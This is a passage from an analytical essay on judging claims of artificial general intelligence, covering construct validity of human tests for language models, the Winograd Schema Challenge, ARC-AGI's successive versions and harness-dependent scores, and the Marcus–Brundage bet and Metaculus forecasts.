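Altmeyer and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who could read off the approximate location of places from an LLM's internal activity when it processed their names. Many people on X were excited by the apparent discovery of a map inside the model. Altmeyer and colleagues then recovered a rough map from a small, untrained network. But they had fed that network a noisy version of the coordinates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's model received only names and had to have learned where the places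 were, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. It still shows that researchers who find a map need to ask how it got there. Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in a revised version after critics objected. Individual researchers may be no less biased than anyone else, but they work among rivals who readily point out their bias.

The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that some researchers shift their standards for bad reasons, in both directions, but we can't tell from them which researchers do this or how often.

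### What a motive leaves open

Suppose somebody repeated the law clerk experiment with AI researchers and found that those with the most to lose raised their standards furthest. We would learn something about the researchers, but we still wouldn't know whether the machine was intelligent, because frightened people can be right. A mother who desperately wants her son to be innocent may be telling the truth when she says he was at home all evening.

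Her wish does matter if her word is our only evidence, because she might have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The same applies to Huang's announcement of AGI. If she produces a dated photograph of him on the sofa, her wish no longer matters because we can examine the photograph.

Most arguments about AGI can be judged without knowing the motives of the people who make them. Block's example of a machine that looks up its answers would be just as good a test of whether conversation requires intelligence if fear of computers had led him to it. Chen and colleagues' argument that we should judge machines as we judge people would be no weaker if all four of them were very fond of their chatbots. Anyone who wants to use motives to settle the question also has to apply them to both sides. The wish to be special could then explain away every sceptic's view and the ELIZA effect every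 believer's, which would leave no views to consider.

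## What a human test measures when a model takes it

To judge whether a test is any good, we need to know its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named for. Someone's reasons for distrusting the test don't tell us this. Construct validity can also be high for some takers and low for others. A breath test measures how much most drivers have drunk, but a sober driver who has just rinsed with mouthwash can get the same reading as a drunk one. Similarly, a model and a person might get the same score on a language test for different reasons, and then we couldn't draw the same conclusions about what else they can do.

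### Why one score predicts another in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and psychologists have since found it in many cultures. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.5, a person who scores above the median on one test has a two-in-three chance of scoring above the median on another. One score is therefore useful but limited evidence of how someone will do on a different test.

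Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for such correlations. In people, the largest one, called g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. Psychologists disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real feature of the mind, such as how fast the brain works. Others think that every test draws on many small skills, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. For example, history and physics exams both require careful reading, so careful readers do better on both.

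When we chat to a stranger and assume that she can plan a journey, we rely less on g than on the fact that almost every adult who can talk can also plan one. The correlations behind g only help us estimate how she ranks among other people. In a class of beginners, the students who are best at French may also be the best at Spanish, even if none of them can order lunch in Spanish. Similarly, a model that is better than other models at language might also be better at planning, but still be much worse at planning than a person who talks equally well.

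### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to be a language test that a system could pass only if it had common sense. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" in place of "feared".

In the first version, "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, so a reader seems to need to know that people have reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the applicants advocate it.

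In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs in place of the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how it worked. Test writers had to avoid pairs that a machine could solve just by knowing which words go together. They couldn't ask whether a racecar or a school bus was going "so fast", for example, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The examiner would pick one sentence from each pair at random, so any trick that ignored the changed word would work only half the time. People get about 95% right.

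Machines did badly at first. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a set of 60 similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that a system scored 57.1% on the original 285 sentences in 2018. Scores then rose quickly on a slightly smaller version of the collection, where one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. The November system used RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on pronoun problems.

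Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and their colleagues concluded that a system could solve the test's problems without common sense. They knew the test well, since Davis had written most of the sentences and Kocijan had built the system that scored 72.5%.

Clues in some of the sentences explain part of the rise. Other researchers found that a machine could solve 37 of the 273 by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. But these 37 sentences can't explain much of the rise, because a system that solved all of them and guessed the rest would have scored only about 57%.

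Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Elazar and others, who attributed the models' high scores to subtler clues, lenient marking and knowledge that had leaked in from the huge training data. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these problems, the scores fell significantly. Marking each sentence separately is lenient because a system that always gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair gets half marks. It would score zero if it had to get both right to earn any credit.

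Kocijan and colleagues think the more basic mistake was to assume that machines must use common sense to solve these problems because people do. A model can instead learn enough patterns from text to solve them. It might then use the fact that small things fit into large ones to interpret a pronoun, but be unable to use it to plan how to load a van. The test also covered only some kinds of common sense, and systems didn't have to explain their answers because nobody had a clear way to mark the explanations.

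The test's designers admit that they changed their minds about what a pass would show, but others had warned them when no machine could do the task. In February 2011, Hofstadter told Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without making machines understand language. A system reached 90% eight years later. Hofstadter's objection turned out to be right about the test, but this doesn't show that today's models lack common sense, because Kocijan and colleagues were judging older ones.

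### Right definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument about giving human exams to machines. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, which is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

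They put the argument in symbols:

- X is the set of all the definitions and examples, right or wrong, that bear on a concept.
- An interpretation f gives each member of X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*.
- F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that a person might have, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set that an LLM might have.
- A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which any f in F<sub>h</sub> that matches f\* on all of S must be f\*.

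A person who answers everything in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. But an LLM might do the same with an interpretation of the concept that no person would have. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams for people are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand things as people do. This condition is stricter than the paper's argument requires. An exam would still be valid for a model whose misunderstandings were nothing like ours, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer. It fails only if the model can misunderstand something and still answer every question correctly.

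To find out how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

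| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate in the top row is twice the share of wrong answers because a model that guessed would get half of those questions right. A rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and the critic halves all of them. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the top row, so the critic's figure of 20% for writing and editing is too low.

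The critic's better objection is that no people took the test. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail. Under their formal definition, a single wrong answer anywhere shows misunderstanding, so a poet who miscounted one syllable would not understand haiku. We need a human failure rate to know how many of the models' errors are slips like this. The critic doubts that the human rate would be as high as 20 or 30%, and accepts the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly.

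The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them separately which it was. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means guessing, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04. But R1 got about half the editing tasks wrong, so a model, like a person, can apparently be consistent and still mistaken.

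More recent work has found similar gaps, though not consistently. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what characters in a story know or believe with how well they use this to predict or judge what the characters do. A model might recognise, for example, that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet, but still predict that she will complain about it. On one benchmark, a Llama model was right about the characters' states of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to apply that knowledge. On another, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at the applied task. The researchers also recovered part of the missing performance, so the models had some of the ability they had failed to show.

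*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) compares models with people. People scored 0.92 when predicting what characters would do given what those characters knew. The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 0.7, and most of the others did little better than chance.

### Whether models' scores rise together

Models' scores on different benchmarks also correlate, generally more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. Four analyses each found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 LLMs. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. *AGC-Bench*, by Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), covers only tests of creativity.

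| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |

Analyses don't always settle on a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models, led by Ryan Burnell, in which the average correlation was 0.56. Burnell's team preferred three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. If they were right, skill with language was partly separate from reasoning even in those models.

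A strong common factor doesn't mean that the models have reached any particular level of ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that people at every level have general intelligence in this statistical sense. A group of weak models could also show a strong common factor, just as a group of beginners could if those who were better at French were also better at Spanish.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the correlations. Two measures can correlate without reflecting a single ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, for example, taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because older children are taller and know more words. Models' scores may correlate for a similar reason, since newer models are usually better at everything. Models also learn from much the same text, and larger models tend to do better. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor was higher in models with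 more parameters, though with diminishing returns.

If scores agree across benchmarks because models have a general ability to solve problems, a model with high scores should also do well on unfamiliar kinds of task. If they agree because of shared training text, it should do well mainly where that text helps. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also warns that many benchmarks may measure almost the same thing. In that case, their agreement adds little evidence.

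Krakauer compared models released at around the same time, which removes some of the effect of age. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90, so comparing old models with new ones can't explain the whole pattern. The average fell to 0.43 among four models released after September 2024, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but if the drop is real, the newer models' abilities are still about as closely related as people's.

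The fall looks different when measured by the factor's share of the variation, which depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. When k tests all correlate equally at r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 63% for four tests and 54% for twelve. Krakauer's figure of 64% for the newer models comes from four benchmarks, so it isn't a sign that their abilities are more unified than people's.

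### Measurement invariance

Before psychologists compare two groups' scores, they should check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Formally, two takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

In the simplest case, the score X is a + bθ plus some luck, where θ is the ability. The number b is how much the score rises with ability, and a is what someone with no ability would get. The test is invariant only if a, b and the role of luck are the same for both groups.

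Suppose a history exam has b = 0.5 for everyone. People who know no history get 20 marks by guessing, so a is 20 for people. Models that know no history get 60 because they have seen similar papers, so a is 60 for models. A score of 70 then means an ability of 100 for a person but only 20 for a model. A model with 75 marks still probably knows more history than a model with 70, but a model with 70 knows far less than a person with 70.

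To check this properly, researchers would have to give the same varied tests to many people and many models, then see whether the same values of a and b fit both groups. This is difficult because many models are closely related, and testing a hundred versions of one model provides less independent evidence than testing a hundred people.

Beaty and colleagues gave people and models five creative tasks, including writing short stories and thinking of new uses for objects, and kept valid results from 201 people and 80 models. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely scores on the tasks rise and fall together, was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people. So doing well on one task predicted doing well on the others better for models than for people. This may mean that the tasks measure something different in models, but alpha also rises when a group contains a wider range of ability. Beaty and colleagues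 didn't run a formal test of invariance, which might have distinguished between these explanations.

### Tests and paid work

Employers usually want to know whether a system can do a job, and Burnell and colleagues accept that tests of mental abilities can't replace trials on the work itself. They think the two kinds of test complement each other. A trial shows whether a system can process a company's invoices, and if it can't, a test of memory or attention might help explain why.

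Marcus and his co-authors argue that models with high benchmark scores can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They cite two studies from 2023, but both estimated which jobs AI might affect without testing AI systems on the work. Direct trials are better evidence, as long as we know how examiners mark the work.

Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If examiners give partial credit, it scores 95%. If they count only jobs finished without mistakes, it scores about 60%. With forty steps, the partial-credit score is still 95%, but the system finishes only 13% of jobs correctly. A customer who wants the system to work unsupervised should care about the lower number, while someone who plans to check each step may care more about the higher one. A partial-credit score on one benchmark therefore can't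 be compared with a score for finished jobs on another.

The choice of work matters just as much. In autumn 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work for 2.5% of them. The same autumn, OpenAI reported that experts judged the best model's work on GDPval to be at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of cases. GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with clear instructions and the necessary files. Agents have since improved, so neither number describes current systems, but someone who saw only one of them at the time would have had a very misleading picture of AI at work.

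Text-only models and systems that can act also need separate treatment. A text-only model can explain how to fill in an expenses form but has no way to fill one in. Developers now train many models to click, type, run programs and respond to the results. Across 67 models, Beaty and colleagues found that those with higher scores on written creative tasks also tended to score higher on an index of tasks that involve acting with tools, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. This doesn't show that a model would learn to act well from text alone, because the companies with the best text models usually also put the most effort into training them to use tools.

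GPT-6 Astra, which has had both kinds of training, helped check the proposed Navier–Stokes proof but failed more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench. A person who could check that proof could probably learn most office routines in a few weeks, but we can't assume the same of Astra without testing it on those routines.

### Which inferences hold

If a model talks sensibly about many subjects for an hour, we can be almost certain that it has mastered grammar and can keep track of a conversation, because the test required both. We can be fairly confident that a model that does better than most on one written benchmark will do better than most on another. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73, which would give such a model about a three-in-four chance of being above the median on the other benchmark if scores were normally distributed. For recent reasoning models, Krakauer's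 small sample suggests that the chance may be closer to two in three.

It is much riskier to infer that a model which talks as well as a person can also plan, learn or work equally well. Fluent conversation should raise our estimate of those other abilities somewhat, since some failures of reasoning would show in conversation. But the human record is a poor guide to how much it should rise. The record of earlier models is a better one, just as a vet can better estimate a dog's lifespan from other dogs than from people. If nineteen of the last twenty models to pass a test could also keep a company's accounts, the next one probably can too, unless its developers trained it very differently.

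Even a perfect score on a test may be no evidence of abilities the test doesn't use. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A person could not have learned that much mathematics without storing long-term memories.

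## How to tell a justified revision from an evasive one

Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and their colleagues stopped trusting the Winograd Schema Challenge after machines passed it, and they could say what it had failed to measure. A critic who merely disliked the idea of intelligent machines might have dropped the test at the same time. We can try to tell the two kinds of critic apart by asking what each now predicts, and whether they changed their minds about the machine as well as the test.

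### What the new position predicts

Ptolemy and the astronomers who followed him placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. They explained the odd movements of the planets with epicycles, small circles that a planet supposedly traced while travelling round a larger one. Adding circles let them fit movements they had already observed, but it didn't lead them to anything new. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 contrasts them with the astronomers who noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Those astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They also calculated where the planet had to be, which made their proposal a testable prediction rather than one more excuse. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune.

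The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew the general distinction. When evidence contradicts a research programme, its supporters usually change something to save it. The programme is progressive if the change leads to new predictions, and degenerating if the change only absorbs the failure. According to gus1365199, we can judge critics of AI the same way. Someone who decides that a test was too easy should be able to say what it missed, and should then build a better test or make a new prediction.

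After Deep Blue won at chess, a critic could have made a justified revision by arguing that the same method would fail at Go, because nobody could write good enough rules for scoring an unfinished position. Later events could have proved this prediction wrong, but it held, since AlphaGo won without such rules. A critic who said only that chess never needed real thought would have been evasive, because nothing that happened later could have counted against the remark, so nobody could learn anything about machines from it.

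A progressive revision can still be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led Galle to Neptune, found that Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Le Verrier's revision wasn't evasive, because he had told people where to look. Lakatos's criterion helps us judge how somebody revised a view, but we still need evidence to find out whether the new view is true.

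### How far a pass should move us

When a system passes a test, some people become more confident in the system's abilities, while others become less confident in the test. A calculation shows that both groups can be partly right.

In this example, as in the earlier ones, someone gives a system a 10% chance of having general intelligence, but they now also give the test a 20% chance of being weak. A system with general intelligence would pass either kind of test 95% of the time. A system without it would pass a sound test 2% of the time and a weak one 60%. We multiply the chance of each of the four combinations of system and test by the chance of a pass in that case.

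| Possibility | Chance before the test | Chance of a pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, sound test | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.0760 |
| General intelligence, weak test | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0190 |
| No general intelligence, sound test | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0144 |
| No general intelligence, weak test | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.1080 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.2174 |

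Once the system has passed, we divide the products we are interested in by the total:

- General intelligence: (0.0760 + 0.0190) / 0.2174 ≈ 44%
- Weak test: (0.0190 + 0.1080) / 0.2174 ≈ 58%

So the chance of general intelligence should rise from 10% to 44%, and the chance that the test is weak from 20% to 58%. Revising only one of them is a mistake. An enthusiast who never considers that the test might be weak would raise the chance of general intelligence to 84%. A sceptic who calls the test weak and stays at 10% is also wrong, because even someone certain from the start that the test was weak should go up to about 15%.

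Now the system passes a second test. If the second test has its own 20% chance of being weak, whatever the first was like, then a system without general intelligence would pass it 13.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60). The chance of general intelligence becomes

(0.437 × 0.95) / (0.437 × 0.95 + 0.563 × 0.136) ≈ 84%.

But the tests may share a flaw, so that either both are weak or neither is. We then multiply each product in the table by that row's chance of a pass a second time. The two rows with general intelligence now add up to 0.0903 and the whole column to 0.1553, so the chance of general intelligence is only about 58%. If any system that passed the first weak test without general intelligence would be certain to pass the second, the chance is about 45%, and the second pass has barely changed our estimate.

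A failure on the second test is even more informative. If the tests' flaws are independent, the chance that the system has general intelligence falls to about 4%, below where it started, and the chance that the first test was weak rises to about 85%. So a sceptic who builds a new test that the system fails has good grounds for rejecting the old one. Those grounds are much weaker if she tried twenty new tests and mentions only the one that the system failed.

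### The ARC-AGI puzzles

We can apply both criteria to ARC-AGI, because its designers have already replaced it twice. Chollet introduced the puzzles together with a definition of intelligence. *ARC-AGI Series*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, gives this definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Chen and colleagues don't count slow learning against LLMs, but Chollet thinks intelligence consists of learning efficiently. Since developers can give a system skill through enough practice or built-in knowledge, a test of efficiency has to limit both.

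Each puzzle in the first version usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. The rule might be, for example, to fill every closed shape with red. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas such as objects and simple counting, which children usually have before the age of four.

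| Version | What was new | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles, each with its own rule | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024, then 75.7% to 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format, with harder rules to combine and interpret | About 3% in spring 2025, 95.0% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 0.50% in March 2026, 62.7% in September 2026 (99.9% with OpenAI's own settings) |

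The jump in December 2024 came from OpenAI's o3, which reached the higher score by using 172 times as much computing power. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result surprising and important, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He raised his opinion of the system while his colleagues were preparing a harder test, as the calculation implies he should. The two people whom ARC Prize reports testing on the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, which counts against the claim some people make that o3 passed the human level.

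*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the second version as a way to distinguish between systems at higher levels of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The designers kept the grids but wrote puzzles that require, for example, assigning meaning to symbols or combining several rules. They also tested the puzzles on members of the public. The 95.0% in the table is OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra.

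The third version tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar game, work out how it behaves, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it. The designers had begun to worry about the old format because of a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, yet its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC-AGI material, though they couldn't tell how much this had helped it. They published this concern in January 2026, when the best result they reported on the second version was 54%, so they did not invent it to explain away the later 95.0%.

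### Whether the revisions were progressive

gus1365199 thinks that the ARC-AGI series is progressive, because each release commits its designers in advance to a description of what is missing. This is mostly right but a little generous. The designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, so low scores at launch show that they searched well. They don't confirm a prediction in the way that finding Neptune did.

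However, the designers have made predictions that could fail. If models had partly learned the grid format, their scores should have fallen when the format changed. They did fall, and the best score on the new games was 0.50%. But the new games also require exploration and planning, so familiarity with the grids can explain only some of the fall.

The designers also wrongly predicted that AI would need many more actions than people even when it finished a game. They had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize published its failed prediction next to the result, which people protecting a conclusion seldom do.

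The probability example suggests why changing the format mattered. The first two versions used the same kind of grid, so a model trained on many such grids might do well on both for the same reason. High scores on both should therefore not count as two independent passes. The games in the third version look different and have no demonstration pairs to copy, so a high score on them adds more evidence. They are not wholly independent of the earlier versions, since the same foundation designed all three and developers had good reason to prepare for each. The games are also closed and predictable, as ARC Prize acknowledges, unlike most real-world situations.

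#### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model decide what to write down for later. The other harness, the provider's adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when told to do no extra reasoning.

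Five weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly because the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning. A company with a low score has an obvious motive to blame the test, but this explanation could be tested. If it was right, the same model would do better on the same games with two settings changed, and OpenAI reported that it did.

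The objection has some merit on fairness. The people who took the test could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, and they would probably have done worse with only their notes. But ARC Prize needs a common set-up to compare models from different companies, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It now publishes both scores. People may reasonably prefer either one as long as they use it for every model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

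When ARC Prize released the games, it announced that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It was therefore not retreating when it did not declare Astra to be AGI after either score. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### When no easy task is left

If a perfect score on each version proves nothing by itself, we need another criterion. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Nobody could ever show that this criterion, taken literally, has been met, however many tasks AI succeeds at, because someone might think of a new one tomorrow. But a single task that is still easy for people and hard for AI would be enough to show that AGI had not arrived.

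But people accept similar claims in practice. Biologists declare a species extinct after searching thoroughly in the right places and finding none, and they withdraw the declaration if somebody photographs one. ARC Prize could do the same by stating beforehand how many designers would look for tasks, how long they would have, and how many tasks they would have to find for it to keep denying that AGI had arrived.

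It would also have to define "easy". At least two people solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but between two and ten people attempted each one, so most people may have failed some of the puzzles they tried. If each person had a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle and ten people tried it, at least two would solve it 99.8% of the time. The designers could then say that people had solved practically every puzzle, although the average person scored only 60%. A machine required to solve them all would have to match the group's combined results.

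The rule is arguably one-sided. A machine could keep setting tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers, and nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. A defender of the rule can reply that AGI by definition means matching people, so the comparison only has to run one way. But the end point is then a test of whether AI can do everything people find easy, which a very intelligent system might fail.

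The gaps between people and AI on successive versions of ARC-AGI have been closing faster. The first version lasted five years before o3's result, scores on the second rose from about 3% to 95.0% in around eighteen months, and the best standard score on the third rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Perhaps the designers are running out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Developers have also paid more attention to ARC-AGI, and four leading companies reported their scores on it in 2025, so part of the acceleration may reflect effort directed at these tests.

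ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. These abilities are important, but ordinary people don't find them easy. If the next version of its benchmark required them, a machine could match ordinary people at everything and still fail. The designers would then have changed the standard of comparison, and they would need to explain why, which they have not had to do so far.

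### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a standard before anyone knew the result. Their bet, made on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, is on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

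| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

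A panel of judges will decide the bet and may consult anyone it likes. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring for each task, within limits on cost, but don't want ten completely separate systems. They have since clarified two tasks. Obituaries must match those in The New York Times in length and quality, which few ordinary adults could manage. The proof task became easier, since a system now needs to succeed only on twenty papers that rely on mathematics already in computer-readable libraries. Marcus and Brundage made these changes three years before the bet ends, when they couldn't yet know whom the changes would help, so the changes deserve less suspicion than they would in December 2027.

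The bet runs for another year, so the tasks have no official result yet. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that AI can learn unfamiliar games quickly, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task on proofs, but that task involves twenty papers, and the AGI Society noted in September that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. Whether a book is of Pulitzer calibre will depend on the judges, however good the models become.

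Forecasters initially favoured Marcus. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gives him an 83% chance of winning, based on forecasts from only 54 people. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a shorter-term prediction by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

To pass, a system must do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them call for a book, screenplay or discovery worthy of a major prize, so a system that did the other seven would still need to manage one of these. A typical university graduate would fall well short. Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries in a tier of evidence that general intelligence doesn't require, and a reader of Marcus's post made a similar point soon after the bet.

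According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited these tasks in his reply to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts outwards, but Marcus and Brundage had taken the tasks from lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024, so the criteria had been in place for well over a year. A better objection is that the two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer must lack it. Someone who uses the list to deny that AGI has arrived needs that further claim.

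### A forecast that moved away

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is another standard fixed in advance. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, and this question opened in January 2020. One integrated system has to meet all four of its criteria:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.
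- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge.
- It does as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

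The question describes its criteria as things that a typical university-educated person could easily do, although three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile. The site later changed the title to refer to the first "weakly general AI system". The criteria are still recognisable, but a system that met them would no longer be called AGI. This is a clear case of keeping a test while changing what passing it is supposed to show.

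On 31 August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. It had moved to 10 November 2027 by early November 2025, and to 23 August 2028 by 26 July 2026. AI improved a great deal over those eleven months, yet the forecast date slipped by sixteen months. An undated copy of the page gives September 2027, so the median may have moved earlier again.

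Much of the delay probably comes from the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, explains that each of four expert judges questioned a machine and a person for 25 minutes, and that the machine had to fool two of them. Judges could look for a weak point and keep attacking it, which the other three criteria don't involve. The machine also had to hide knowledge that few people have, such as the exact population of Norway. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail about 31% of the time by chance, because it would fool each judge only half the time.

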